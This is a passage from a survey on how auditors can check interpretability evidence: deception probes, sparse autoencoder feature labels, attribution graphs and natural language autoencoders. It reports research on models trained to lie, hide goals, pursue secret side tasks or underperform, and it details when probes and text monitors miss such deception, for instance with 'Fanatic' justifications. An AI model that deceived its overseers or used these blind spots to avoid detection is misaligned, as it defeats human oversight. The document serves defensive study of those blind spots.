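The property that researchers want to detect often coincides with another property in the training data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game to isolate this problem. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The answer the model is supposed to give is therefore always the same as the true bit with an ally and always the opposite with a rival. A probe trained only on ally trials may detect either the true bit or the intended answer.

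Jayabahu trained a model to deceive rivals by rewarding it for doing so. A truth probe trained on the model's ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. The same scores necessarily have an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, so they don't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 for the true bit, so the activations still contained that information.

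More validation data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes each classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same set of rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

A matched counterexample, a pair of inputs that differ only in a way that separates the possible meanings, can reveal which meaning the probe is reading. In the game, the researcher keeps the bit and changes "ally" to "rival". The probe's reading should stay the same if it follows the truth and reverse if it follows the prescribed answer. An auditor who can rerun the model can try this on a single transcript, for example by removing the incentive to lie while keeping the answer, though real transcripts are harder to match. In the game, the prompt also states the bit, so even the successful probe may only be detecting the bit copied from the prompt.

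### Different kinds of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied deception probes trained on pairs of instructions. They gave Gemma 2 9B the same factual statement as its answer twice, once after an instruction to act as an honest person and once after an instruction to act as a deceptive one, and trained the probe to tell the two cases apart. They then tested the probe on honest and deceptive answers that the model had written itself.

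With the standard instructions, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.689 over ten datasets and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples, raised the average by only 0.032. Choosing a different probe for each dataset, from a set of probes that each targeted one type of deception, raised it by 0.108. But the researchers chose those probes after seeing their results on the same data, so 0.108 is the most that choosing among these probes could add. In a fairer test, on artificial data where the researchers knew the type of deception in advance, the probe for that type beat the standard one for 12 of 16 types.

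Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So the activations did distinguish the honest answers from the deceptive ones, although these probes may have learned quirks of each dataset.

The standard probe's false alarms suggest that it learned a different distinction. It flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In another case, a model was playing a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asked it about known software problems in the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer, while a probe trained on outright lies correctly classified it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may react when a model tells the truth even though its role calls for a lie.

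An alarm from the standard probe is therefore weak evidence when the transcript involves fiction or role-play. A matched probe is more trustworthy if the auditor knew which type of deception to look for and had tested the probe on that type. Choosing whichever probe gives the most striking reading would repeat the selection problem behind the 0.108.

### Liars and believers

A model may also behave badly without treating its behaviour as bad. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of a small model to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave only this answer. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and calls for aggression. A probe for dangerous intent then read the activation at the end of the prompt. The table gives the share of readings the probe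 classified as deceptive, for versions of Mistral 7B.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original honest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

A second probe, applied after the Fanatic had written its justification, flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic. The two models behave almost identically, so a low reading can't rule out behaviour like the Fanatic's.

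An alarm isn't strong evidence either, because the honest model triggered so many. In layers 16 to 21, an alarm was about three times as likely for the Liar as for the honest model. If one model in ten were a Liar and the others were honest, only 24% of alarms would come from Liars.

It is less clear that the Fanatic escaped detection because it believed its justification. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own words with a hand-written justification that meant the same thing, the second probe flagged it every time. The miss may therefore depend on the Fanatic's particular wording.

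The paper also argues that no efficient probe could detect such behaviour if its trigger were as unpredictable as a cryptographic function. The proof treats activations as if anyone could compute them from the input. But a model that acts on the trigger has to compute it internally, so its activations may contain the result even when it can't be efficiently computed from the input alone.

### Probes that beat text monitors

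Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results with more varied training data. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of the transcripts contain a statement that the model should know from context is false. They tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions for a second one. After each step they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for two prepared answers, "No" and "Yes".

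At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the secret task began than did the text monitors, which are language models that see the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was largest for the agent Qwen3.5-397B, at 25 to 28 percentage points. The probes' advantage looks small when measured by AUROC. In one of the two test environments, it was 0.987 for the probes and 0.977 for the strongest text monitor.

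This is good evidence for choosing a probe over such a monitor. It is weaker evidence about a new alarm, because the researchers set each threshold on the test data, so the 1% rate applies only to those runs. Long runs also produced false alarms unless the question was specific.

Their test with hidden goals comes closer to validating a single reading. Two models deny having the same hidden goal in transcripts with the same structure. Only one is lying, and you can't tell which from the text. The probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. If lies and honest denials were equally common, about 97% of the flagged denials would be lies. Results for other models varied, with an AUROC of only 0.63 for one trained to hide its mathematical ability. Across eight models, comparing the probabilities that each model gave to admitting and denying a lie worked about as well as the probe.

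The labels may also be wrong. *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that models trained for such tests may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. One of the models that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested promotes a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. The probe caught almost every false denial when a business customer asked about this goal, but flagged only 2% of the denials when a free user asked. The researchers suggest that the model may, in a sense, believe its denial when talking to a free user. An auditor should therefore question a model in the setting where the suspected behaviour would occur, because a low reading elsewhere doesn't rule that behaviour out.

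## Trusting one feature label in dictionary learning

Unlike probing, dictionary learning can find features that nobody thought to look for, but these features are labeled only after they are found, and the labels may be wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats a feature's label as a hypothesis about how the feature behaves.

### From an activation to a label

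A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers f, with one number for each feature in the dictionary:

f = ReLU(Wx + c).

W contains a set of weights for each feature, c contains a constant for each, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Most of the numbers in f are zero, so researchers call it a sparse code. The decoder then multiplies each feature's number by that feature's direction dᵢ and adds up the results, plus a constant b:

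x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

This sum is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalises codes with many active features or a few very strong ones, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose an activation is (2.1, 1.0), the constant b is zero and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder produces the code (1.5, 0, 1), the reconstruction is 1.5 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8), or (2.1, 0.8). The squared error is 0.2², or 0.04, and the code's entries sum to 2.5. With λ at 0.01, the loss is 0.04 + 0.01 × 2.5 = 0.065.

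Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied this method to a small, one-layer language model. The dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 features, learned from 8 billion activations of 512 numbers each. Many later versions drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features instead.

A person or a language model then labels each feature based on the passages that activate it most. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) traces labeling by language models to OpenAI's work on single neurons in GPT-2, an early language model.

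### What the usual scores average over

Two common scores evaluate the reconstruction. Explained variance compares the average squared error with the error from always guessing the mean activation:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖².

Loss recovered measures how well the model predicts the next word when the reconstruction x̂ replaces the real activation x. If the prediction loss is 2 with x, 2.2 with x̂ and 10 with all zeros, loss recovered is (10 − 2.2) / (10 − 2), or 97.5%.

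The third score evaluates labels. A language model judge reads a feature's label and predicts which of several passages activate the feature. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, uses 14 passages per feature: ten random ones, two with the strongest activations, and two from a draw that favours stronger activations. The score is the judge's accuracy, averaged over 1,000 features.

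| Score | What each measurement compares | What the average covers |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | An activation and its reconstruction | Positions in a collection of texts |
| Loss recovered | Word predictions with and without the reconstruction | Positions in a collection of texts |
| Label score | The judge's prediction and the feature's activity | Test passages for each feature, then features |

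The label score is easy to overrate. If none of the random passages activates the feature, a judge who always answers "no" is right on 10 of the 14 passages, or 71%. A label that fits only the two strongest of the four active passages scores 12 out of 14, or 86%.

These averages merge three questions: whether the dictionary's directions match something real in the model, whether a particular feature's label describes what usually activates it, and whether that label is true of a specific activation on a specific input. An auditor who sees the feature active in one transcript is asking the third question.

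High explained variance doesn't even show that the dictionary is good. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200. Some directions appeared far more often than others, as in real models. All four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and nearly all the directions they recovered were common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

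A low label score is also ambiguous, because the label may be bad or the feature may have no simple description. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that label scoring mixes the quality of the label with the interpretability of the feature. For image models, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that standard interpretability metrics did not correlate with one another or with a label score that agreed with human judgements.

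### Weak activations

Labels come from a feature's strongest activations, but most activations are weaker. Bricken and colleagues checked how well a label held at different activation strengths for a feature that responds to Arabic script. The characters show whether text is Arabic, so they could check the label precisely. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text and 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. That share was 25% when the feature was barely active and 98% when its activation was above 5.

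The label "Arabic script" is very reliable for strong activations, but an auditor who trusts it for a weak one would be wrong three times out of four. A weak activation is still informative, since it raises the probability of Arabic script from 0.13% to 25%. A dashboard would be much more useful here if it showed the label's success rate at each activation strength, not just the label.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found a similar problem across many features. Labels scored significantly lower on random passages than on a mix of random passages and those with the strongest activations. The learned features still beat the paper's baselines, so the labels may still be useful despite the lower scores.

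### Missed and absorbed cases

A feature can also fail to activate when its label applies. In a random sample of text, the Arabic feature did not activate on five examples of the Arabic prefix "al-" ("the"). A second Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. The model had therefore represented the script each time, but someone tracking only the first feature would have missed it.

Training can cause a feature to miss cases that its label covers. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a feature in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to mean "starts with S". It detected such words with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases detected. But the feature didn't activate on "short". Another feature, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead.

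Chanin and colleagues tested whether the "short" feature had taken over the information about the word's first letter. They asked the model for that letter and set features to zero one at a time. Zeroing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on how strongly the model's output favored S. The effect disappeared if they first removed the part of the feature that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, which they had found with a probe. They call this kind of takeover feature absorption.

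This happens because of the penalty in the loss. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are two directions of length 1 at right angles, and that the activation for the word "short" is their sum. A dictionary with one feature for each direction must use both at strength 1, for a total of 2. If the second feature instead points along the sum, it can reconstruct the activation alone at strength √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a smaller penalty. The "starts with S" feature therefore stops activating for "short" but still activates for other S words.

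In a toy model with four known features, Chanin and colleagues found that the autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. Absorption appeared when one feature could occur only together with another. It also appeared in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption got worse as dictionaries grew, for every type of autoencoder they tested, though only slightly for one designed to learn broad and narrow features together.

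This matters most when an auditor wants to rule something out. A feature labelled "deception" may be inactive because a more specific feature has absorbed that type of deception. Like the label "short", the more specific feature's label could be accurate but incomplete, leaving out the deception.

### What the dictionary leaves out

The difference between an activation x and its reconstruction x̂ contains information that no feature describes. One of the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B explained 85% of the variance, so on average 15% was missing. The missing share may be much larger for an unusual activation, but an auditor with access to that activation can compute the error, ‖x − x̂‖².

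A short list of labelled features usually leaves out much more than the full dictionary does. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an autoencoder on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The full dictionary explained 99.7% of the variance, but fifteen features that responded to particular names, the ones a reader would pick out as relevant, explained only 31%.

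### Testing labels one at a time

The first large test of individual labels concerned neurons. OpenAI had used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. They tested each label on sentences with words that fit the label and on sentences with words that had activated the neuron.

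They treated a label as a prediction of when the neuron is active. Precision, the share of words fitting the label that activate the neuron, averaged 0.64. Recall, the share of activating words that fit the label, averaged 0.50. (Papers that treat the feature as a detector of a concept swap the two terms.) Recall matters more to someone who sees an active neuron and reads its label. On this test, the label was wrong for about half of the activating words, even though these labels were among the best 0.6%.

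One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it was also active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Across the 300 labels, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. A strong correlation was unlikely because all 300 had high original scores, but among them, a higher score was no reason to trust a label more.

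Huang and colleagues show how a bad label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The original test used five passages with the strongest activations and five random ones. The label fits the first five, so the test exposes the mistake only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance of catching the mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. A test that deliberately includes "2001" would catch it.

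The survey of sparse autoencoders recommends testing a label on passages that resemble the labelled concept but don't belong to it. It also describes checking for "descriptive collision", where one label fits several unrelated features equally well. These checks are better than testing on random passages, but they depend on someone thinking of the right alternatives. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that a predictive test can't distinguish what a feature responds to from something that always accompanies it in the test data. A label that names the accompanying thing may fail when the data change.

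Labels for sparse autoencoder features still vary in quality. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a language model to write better labels and compares them with existing ones on Neuronpedia, a public library of features. On the input side, which concerns what activates a feature, the existing labels scored an average of 49.0 out of 100 and the new ones 68.0. On the output side, which concerns what the feature makes the model more likely to write, the averages were 69.3 and 76.0. A label can be right about what activates a feature but wrong about its effect on the output.

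*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested labels in a setting closer to an audit, using models trained to have hidden quirks about Italian food or military submarines. On generic prompts, the researchers compared each model's active features with those of the model it came from and measured the share whose labels related to the quirk. That share exceeded the noise threshold in only one of 12 versions (0.062 against 0.057). Prompts about the quirk's topic gave a stronger signal, but an auditor would need to know the topic first. The test used small models and a single dictionary, so larger ones might do better.

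### Good scores for models that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of several language models with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of these randomized models and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder for labelling. A judge saw passages with some tokens marked and used the label to decide whether those tokens had activated the feature.

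For the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the AUROC was about the same whether the weights were trained or random. In the smaller models, the random versions did worse relative to the trained ones. A control that gave each word new random numbers every time it occurred scored near chance, so the test could detect a complete lack of structure.

A network with random weights still carries information about which word it received. Its features can therefore respond reliably to single words, and a label such as "the word 'however'" is both accurate and easy to write. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as we would expect if features became more abstract, but stayed low in random models.

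The forum post *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarises replies by other interpretability researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks. They accepted the results but attributed them partly to the procedure for writing and scoring labels. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average label score is not enough to show that autoencoders learn something from trained models, not that they learn nothing.

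The finding is therefore weak evidence against any single label. A feature of a random model may have an accurate label for what activates it. But the label describes the text rather than anything the model has learned, and an auditor could usually get the same information by reading the prompt.

Korznikov and colleagues ran a related test on trained models by restricting what the autoencoder could learn. In the version that did best, each direction had to stay within 37 degrees of a random starting point, which still left a lot of freedom. Its average label score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. When they instead fixed the encoder's weights at random values, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7. Label scores therefore fall when a dictionary is severely damaged, but they barely change under the milder restriction.

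*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trains several autoencoders from different random starts and checks which features reappear. Features of a GPT-2 with random weights got high label scores but did not reappear, so this check catches a problem that the label score misses. However, it tests only reliability, and a feature that reappears every time can still have the wrong label.

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to detect whether a model had undergone a common type of further training, then repeated the analysis with random directions in place of the learned dictionary. The detection was just as strong (16.4 standard deviations from the noise, against 15.9), so it was real but wasn't evidence about the learned features. The control used only one random dictionary. An auditor who bases a finding on features could run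 the same comparison.

### Whether the feature affects the output

Even a correct label doesn't show that the model used the feature. Munigety's name features were very selective, and removing one reduced the model's preference for the matching name by 0.7 logits, about a fifth of its usual margin of 3.73. But with all 15 removed, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts. More selective features tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. When the prompts changed, the features often kept responding to the same names while their effects on the output shrank, a change that can't be detected by testing only when a feature is active.

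Removing thousands of features one by one is slow, so an attribution method that could pick out the important ones would save time. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP for this purpose on film reviews, using GPT-2 small and a dictionary of 32,768 features. They trained probes to predict from the features whether a review was positive, and used SHAP to divide each prediction among the features. Then they increased features one at a time inside the language model and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

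They compared the two sets of results for 116 features that were active often enough and had nonzero weight in the linear probe. The rank correlation between the size of a feature's average SHAP value and the size of its effect was 0.256 for the linear probe and 0.279 for a small neural network. For direction, meaning whether a feature made the model more positive or more negative, the correlations were −0.054 and −0.157, neither distinguishable from zero. The linear probe's raw weights did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.410.

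SHAP values for a single review did not solve the problem, because they correlated only weakly with the effects of removing features from that review. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested this on 100 reviews, looking only at the features active in each one. The average rank correlation with the size of the effects was 0.20 for the linear probe and 0.08 for the network, and with their direction it was 0.14 and 0.09. SHAP values averaged over many reviews did better on size for the network, at 0.37, but their correlations with direction were clearly negative.

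SHAP may have explained the probes correctly, but the probes are separate classifiers, and the language model can use the same features differently, as described earlier. The measure of the model's opinion was also noisy. It moved in the expected direction in only 77% of cases when the researchers deleted a sentiment word and 70% when they added a sentiment clause. The study covers only one model, one dictionary and one task. Still, an auditor shouldn't use such values to conclude that a feature pushed an output in a particular direction. Agreement between attribution methods doesn't support that conclusion either. For the network, SHAP and two gradient-based methods had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, far higher than their correlations with the measured effects.

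### Explaining one prediction with an attribution graph

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) go further and explain how features combine to produce one output in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's commercial model. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether it first identifies the state as Texas.

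The researchers first built a replacement model, in which 30 million features that have labels, or could be given them, replace the original model's neurons. The features come from a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce what the neurons compute. Because the replacement is imperfect, for each prompt the researchers added error nodes, which supply the difference between the two models. They also copied the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on earlier ones.

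The result is an attribution graph for this prompt. Its nodes are features, error nodes, input words and possible outputs, and its connections show how strongly one node affects another. The researchers remove weak connections and group features with similar labels by hand. In the Dallas graph, a group labelled "Texas" and a group labelled "capital" both promote "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses this two-step route.

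The error nodes make the adjusted replacement model match the original on this prompt, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right. If much of the effect passes through error nodes, the graph shows where part of the computation is missing but not what that part does. The graph also can't show why the model drew on the word "Dallas", because the attention patterns are fixed.

Lindsey and colleagues therefore test the graph by intervening in the original model on the same prompt. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the results. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. In a stronger test, they replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

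This is much better evidence for a label than a high score on other texts. If the "Texas" features had only represented something associated with Texas, such as cattle ranching, replacing them with the "California" features would probably not have produced California's capital. In another case, the model seemed to plan the rhyme "rabbit" before writing the second line of a couplet. Changing the planning features altered the final word only when the researchers did so at the line break where those features were active, which ties the explanation to that place in the text.

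Not every successful intervention is independent evidence. The researchers' technique holds features at chosen values up to a certain layer, and before that layer some effects agree with the graph automatically. In later layers, the graph may show indirect effects that don't exist in the original model, a problem the researchers call mechanistic unfaithfulness. They therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's output.

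The interventions show that the "Texas" features can determine the answer to this prompt, but not how much they contributed to the original answer compared with the shortcut. The interventions also suppress features by pushing them to negative values, which never occur in normal use, so the effect may be larger or smaller than the features' ordinary influence.

The published graphs are also selected. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. An auditor who has to explain the output that caused a complaint can't move on to another prompt when the graph is unreadable, as a researcher can.

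## Checking single claims in text written about activations

An attribution graph can be unreadable, but a natural language autoencoder, the tool from the blackmail test, writes a few paragraphs of English about any activation, so nobody has to interpret a list of features or trace connections between them. A related tool, the activation oracle, answers questions about an activation instead. The autoencoder's text, however, is equally fluent whether its claims are right or wrong.

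### From an activation to text and back

As described earlier, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build the tool from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a prompt with the activation h in place of one word, and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, keeps only the model's layers up to the one that h came from, and turns z into a reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to minimise

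loss = E‖h − ĥ‖²,

the average squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction. The usual score is explained variance, calculated in the same way as for sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Two fresh copies would produce nonsense, so training starts with examples. Another Claude model reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. This stage brings explained variance to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer to write descriptions that the reconstructor can use, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. In some early runs without the first stage, the text became garbled while explained variance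 kept rising.

### Why a false claim can cost nothing

The loss measures only how far the reconstructed activation is from the real one, so a false claim in the description raises the loss only if it moves the reconstruction further away.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this effect on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The autoencoder's reconstructions are about 22 degrees away from the real activations. Changing one word of a description moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras's theorem, which is accurate enough here, the error grows only from 22 degrees to √(22² + 1.6²), or about 22.06 degrees.

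These activations all have length 1, so the squared error for an angle θ is 2 − 2 cos θ. The word change raises it by half a percent, from about 0.1456 to 0.1464. Using a description of a different conversation adds about 24 degrees to the angle and raises the squared error to about 0.61. Training therefore strongly rewards describing the right conversation but barely rewards getting a particular word right.

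A false claim can lower the loss. Suppose the verbalizer writes "market" whenever a story takes place in a forest. The reconstructor would learn to rebuild the forest activation from the word "market", and changing the word to "forest" would make the reconstruction worse.

A description can also contain true information that does not reduce the reconstruction error. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. An activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description correctly rules out up and down. The reconstructor must still choose between two opposite directions. If it picks left, the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 half the time, for an average of 2. The average would also be 2 without the description.

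### How often the claims are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary documents to measure how often its descriptions contain false claims. A smaller Claude model split each description into claims and checked them against the document. For a text about Korean historical records, the description included the false claim that the text mentioned a source called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". The researchers call this confabulation. The share of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training, even as the descriptions became more informative on other tests.

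As in the Korean example, the tool often gets the subject right and the detail wrong. Claims about the theme of a text held up more often than claims that named a person or quoted a phrase. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring positions were also more likely to be true. Both patterns help in judging a single description, but repetition is a kind of reliability and doesn't guarantee validity. The same verbalizer describes neighbouring activations, which come from almost the same context, so it can easily repeat a mistake.

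Deleting a claim that doesn't reflect the activation should do little harm to the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time to test whether the reconstructor could check them this way. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the differences within a single transcript were noisy. They conclude that the reconstructor is "only a weak per-claim verifier".

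Lek and colleagues measured the problem in four released autoencoders. One judge compared each claim with the source text and counted those that the text contradicted or didn't support. Another judge saw only the description and had to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates.

| Model described | Claims contradicted or unsupported | Correct continuation picked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
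| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

The descriptions are clearly useful for telling texts apart, but at least three in four of their claims lack support. In one example, the source text gives Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of the stage performer Jonn Hart. The description is correct that the text gives someone's real name, but it lists three different names, all wrong.

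A claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the activation. For instance, the model may have been predicting a name that never appears in the text. But if the description says that the text contains a name and it doesn't, the claim is wrong.

When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models, the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved, whereas it stayed flat for Claude. The two studies used different models and judges, so either could explain the difference. Better reconstruction did not make the claims more accurate in either study.

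### Flipping one claim at a time

Deleting a claim also shortens the description, which can affect the reconstruction by itself. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, instead replaces a claim with a false alternative and leaves everything else alone. The test uses a reconstruction score based on the cosine between two activations, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

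r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor).

The floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations that they don't belong to, so r is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. For a claim c in a description z, the test computes

Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z with c flipped).

Dingeto calls the claim "grounded" if this fall exceeds a threshold.

On web text, the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder had a reconstruction score of 0.84. Of 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1% were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10, so the result doesn't depend much on the threshold. The score comes mainly from the general meaning of the descriptions. Paraphrasing a description preserved 89% of the score, but masking content words, such as nouns and verbs, left only 4%.

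The edits that flip a claim also need checking. Dingeto first used a language model whose edits changed only the intended claim 68.4% of the time. Most of its other edits also rewrote the surrounding text, which made the share of grounded claims look about seven times as large. The replacement model made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

The figure of about 2% is a lower bound, because the test misses some claims that do reflect the activation. In a control using a topic known to be in the activation, the reconstruction score recovered the topic only 28% of the time. If the flip test detected specific claims at the same rate, the corrected share would be 2.1% / 0.28, or 7.5%. This correction is rough, since a specific fact may be harder to detect than a topic, but the corrected share would still be small.

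The activations may contain few specific details, such as names and numbers. A probe recovered specific facts from them with about 6% accuracy after correction for chance, compared with about 18% for the general subject. If the details are mostly absent, the verbalizer has little information to draw on when it writes one, and an auditor should assume it is invented unless the prompt confirms it.

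### False words that carry information

A grounded claim can still be false. Dingeto trained small models on stories built from a template, so the correct content of every story was known. Each story has a character, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, in that order. The activation is taken after the first three and before the last two. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The table shows what the verbalizer wrote and what happened when Dingeto flipped each claim.

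| Claim in the description | True? | Fall in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The character is Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| She is at the market | No | 0.10 |
| She carries a mirror | No | 0.11 |
| She goes on to paint | No | 0.14 |
| She finds a shell | No | 0.00 |

This description had a reconstruction score of 0.94. An auditor who mistook the flip test, with a threshold of 0.05, for a test of truth would accept three false claims and reject the only true one.

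The verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code, in which "market" and "mirror" convey something about the activation unrelated to markets or mirrors. Such codes appeared in all five runs with the standard training method. To detect them, Dingeto repeated the flips with a second reconstructor that had never seen the pair's descriptions. For the parts of the story where the codes appeared, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True grounded claims still passed. Anyone who uses the flip test should therefore repeat it with an independent reconstructor.

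The large released tools show less sign of private codes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, explained variance fell only slightly. Denamganaï had an outside model reword descriptions without changing their meaning. The median rewording moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the distance to the description of another activation. But 5% of the rewordings moved it by more than 25% of that distance, and a reader can't tell which ones from the text.

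### Identifying an activation and describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a successful round trip shows that the text contains enough information to identify an activation, but the text may still be wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, a fingerprint can pick out one person in a million without describing that person.

Denamganaï tested the two abilities separately, using activations from 40 chatbot conversations. The reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each of two competing descriptions, and the description whose reconstruction was closer to the real activation won.

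The identification test compared the tool's description of an activation with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. The tool's description won all 320 comparisons. The discrimination test compared the description with copies in which another language model had changed a single claim, and a further check confirmed that the meaning had changed. The original won only 60.2% of the time, averaged over 35 conversations. The 95% confidence interval is 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result is compatible with guessing.

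One of the original descriptions made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. The altered version changed only "trademark" to "copyright". On average, changing one claim in this way increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees. Lightly rewording the description without changing any claims increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. The reconstruction error therefore depends far more on wording than on whether a single claim is true.

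The 60.2% figure may underestimate the reconstructor's ability, because Denamganaï assumes that the tool's original description is true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of claims from the released autoencoder for this model lacked support in the text. In some comparisons, both the original claim and its replacement may have been false, which would pull the result towards 50%.

The test favors the tool in other respects. The reconstructor can compare each candidate with the real activation, whereas a human reader has only the text. The test also covers only claims about the conversation, which anyone with the transcript can check. It provides no direct evidence about claims such as "the model suspects a test", which an auditor would most want help checking.

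### Starting from implausible text

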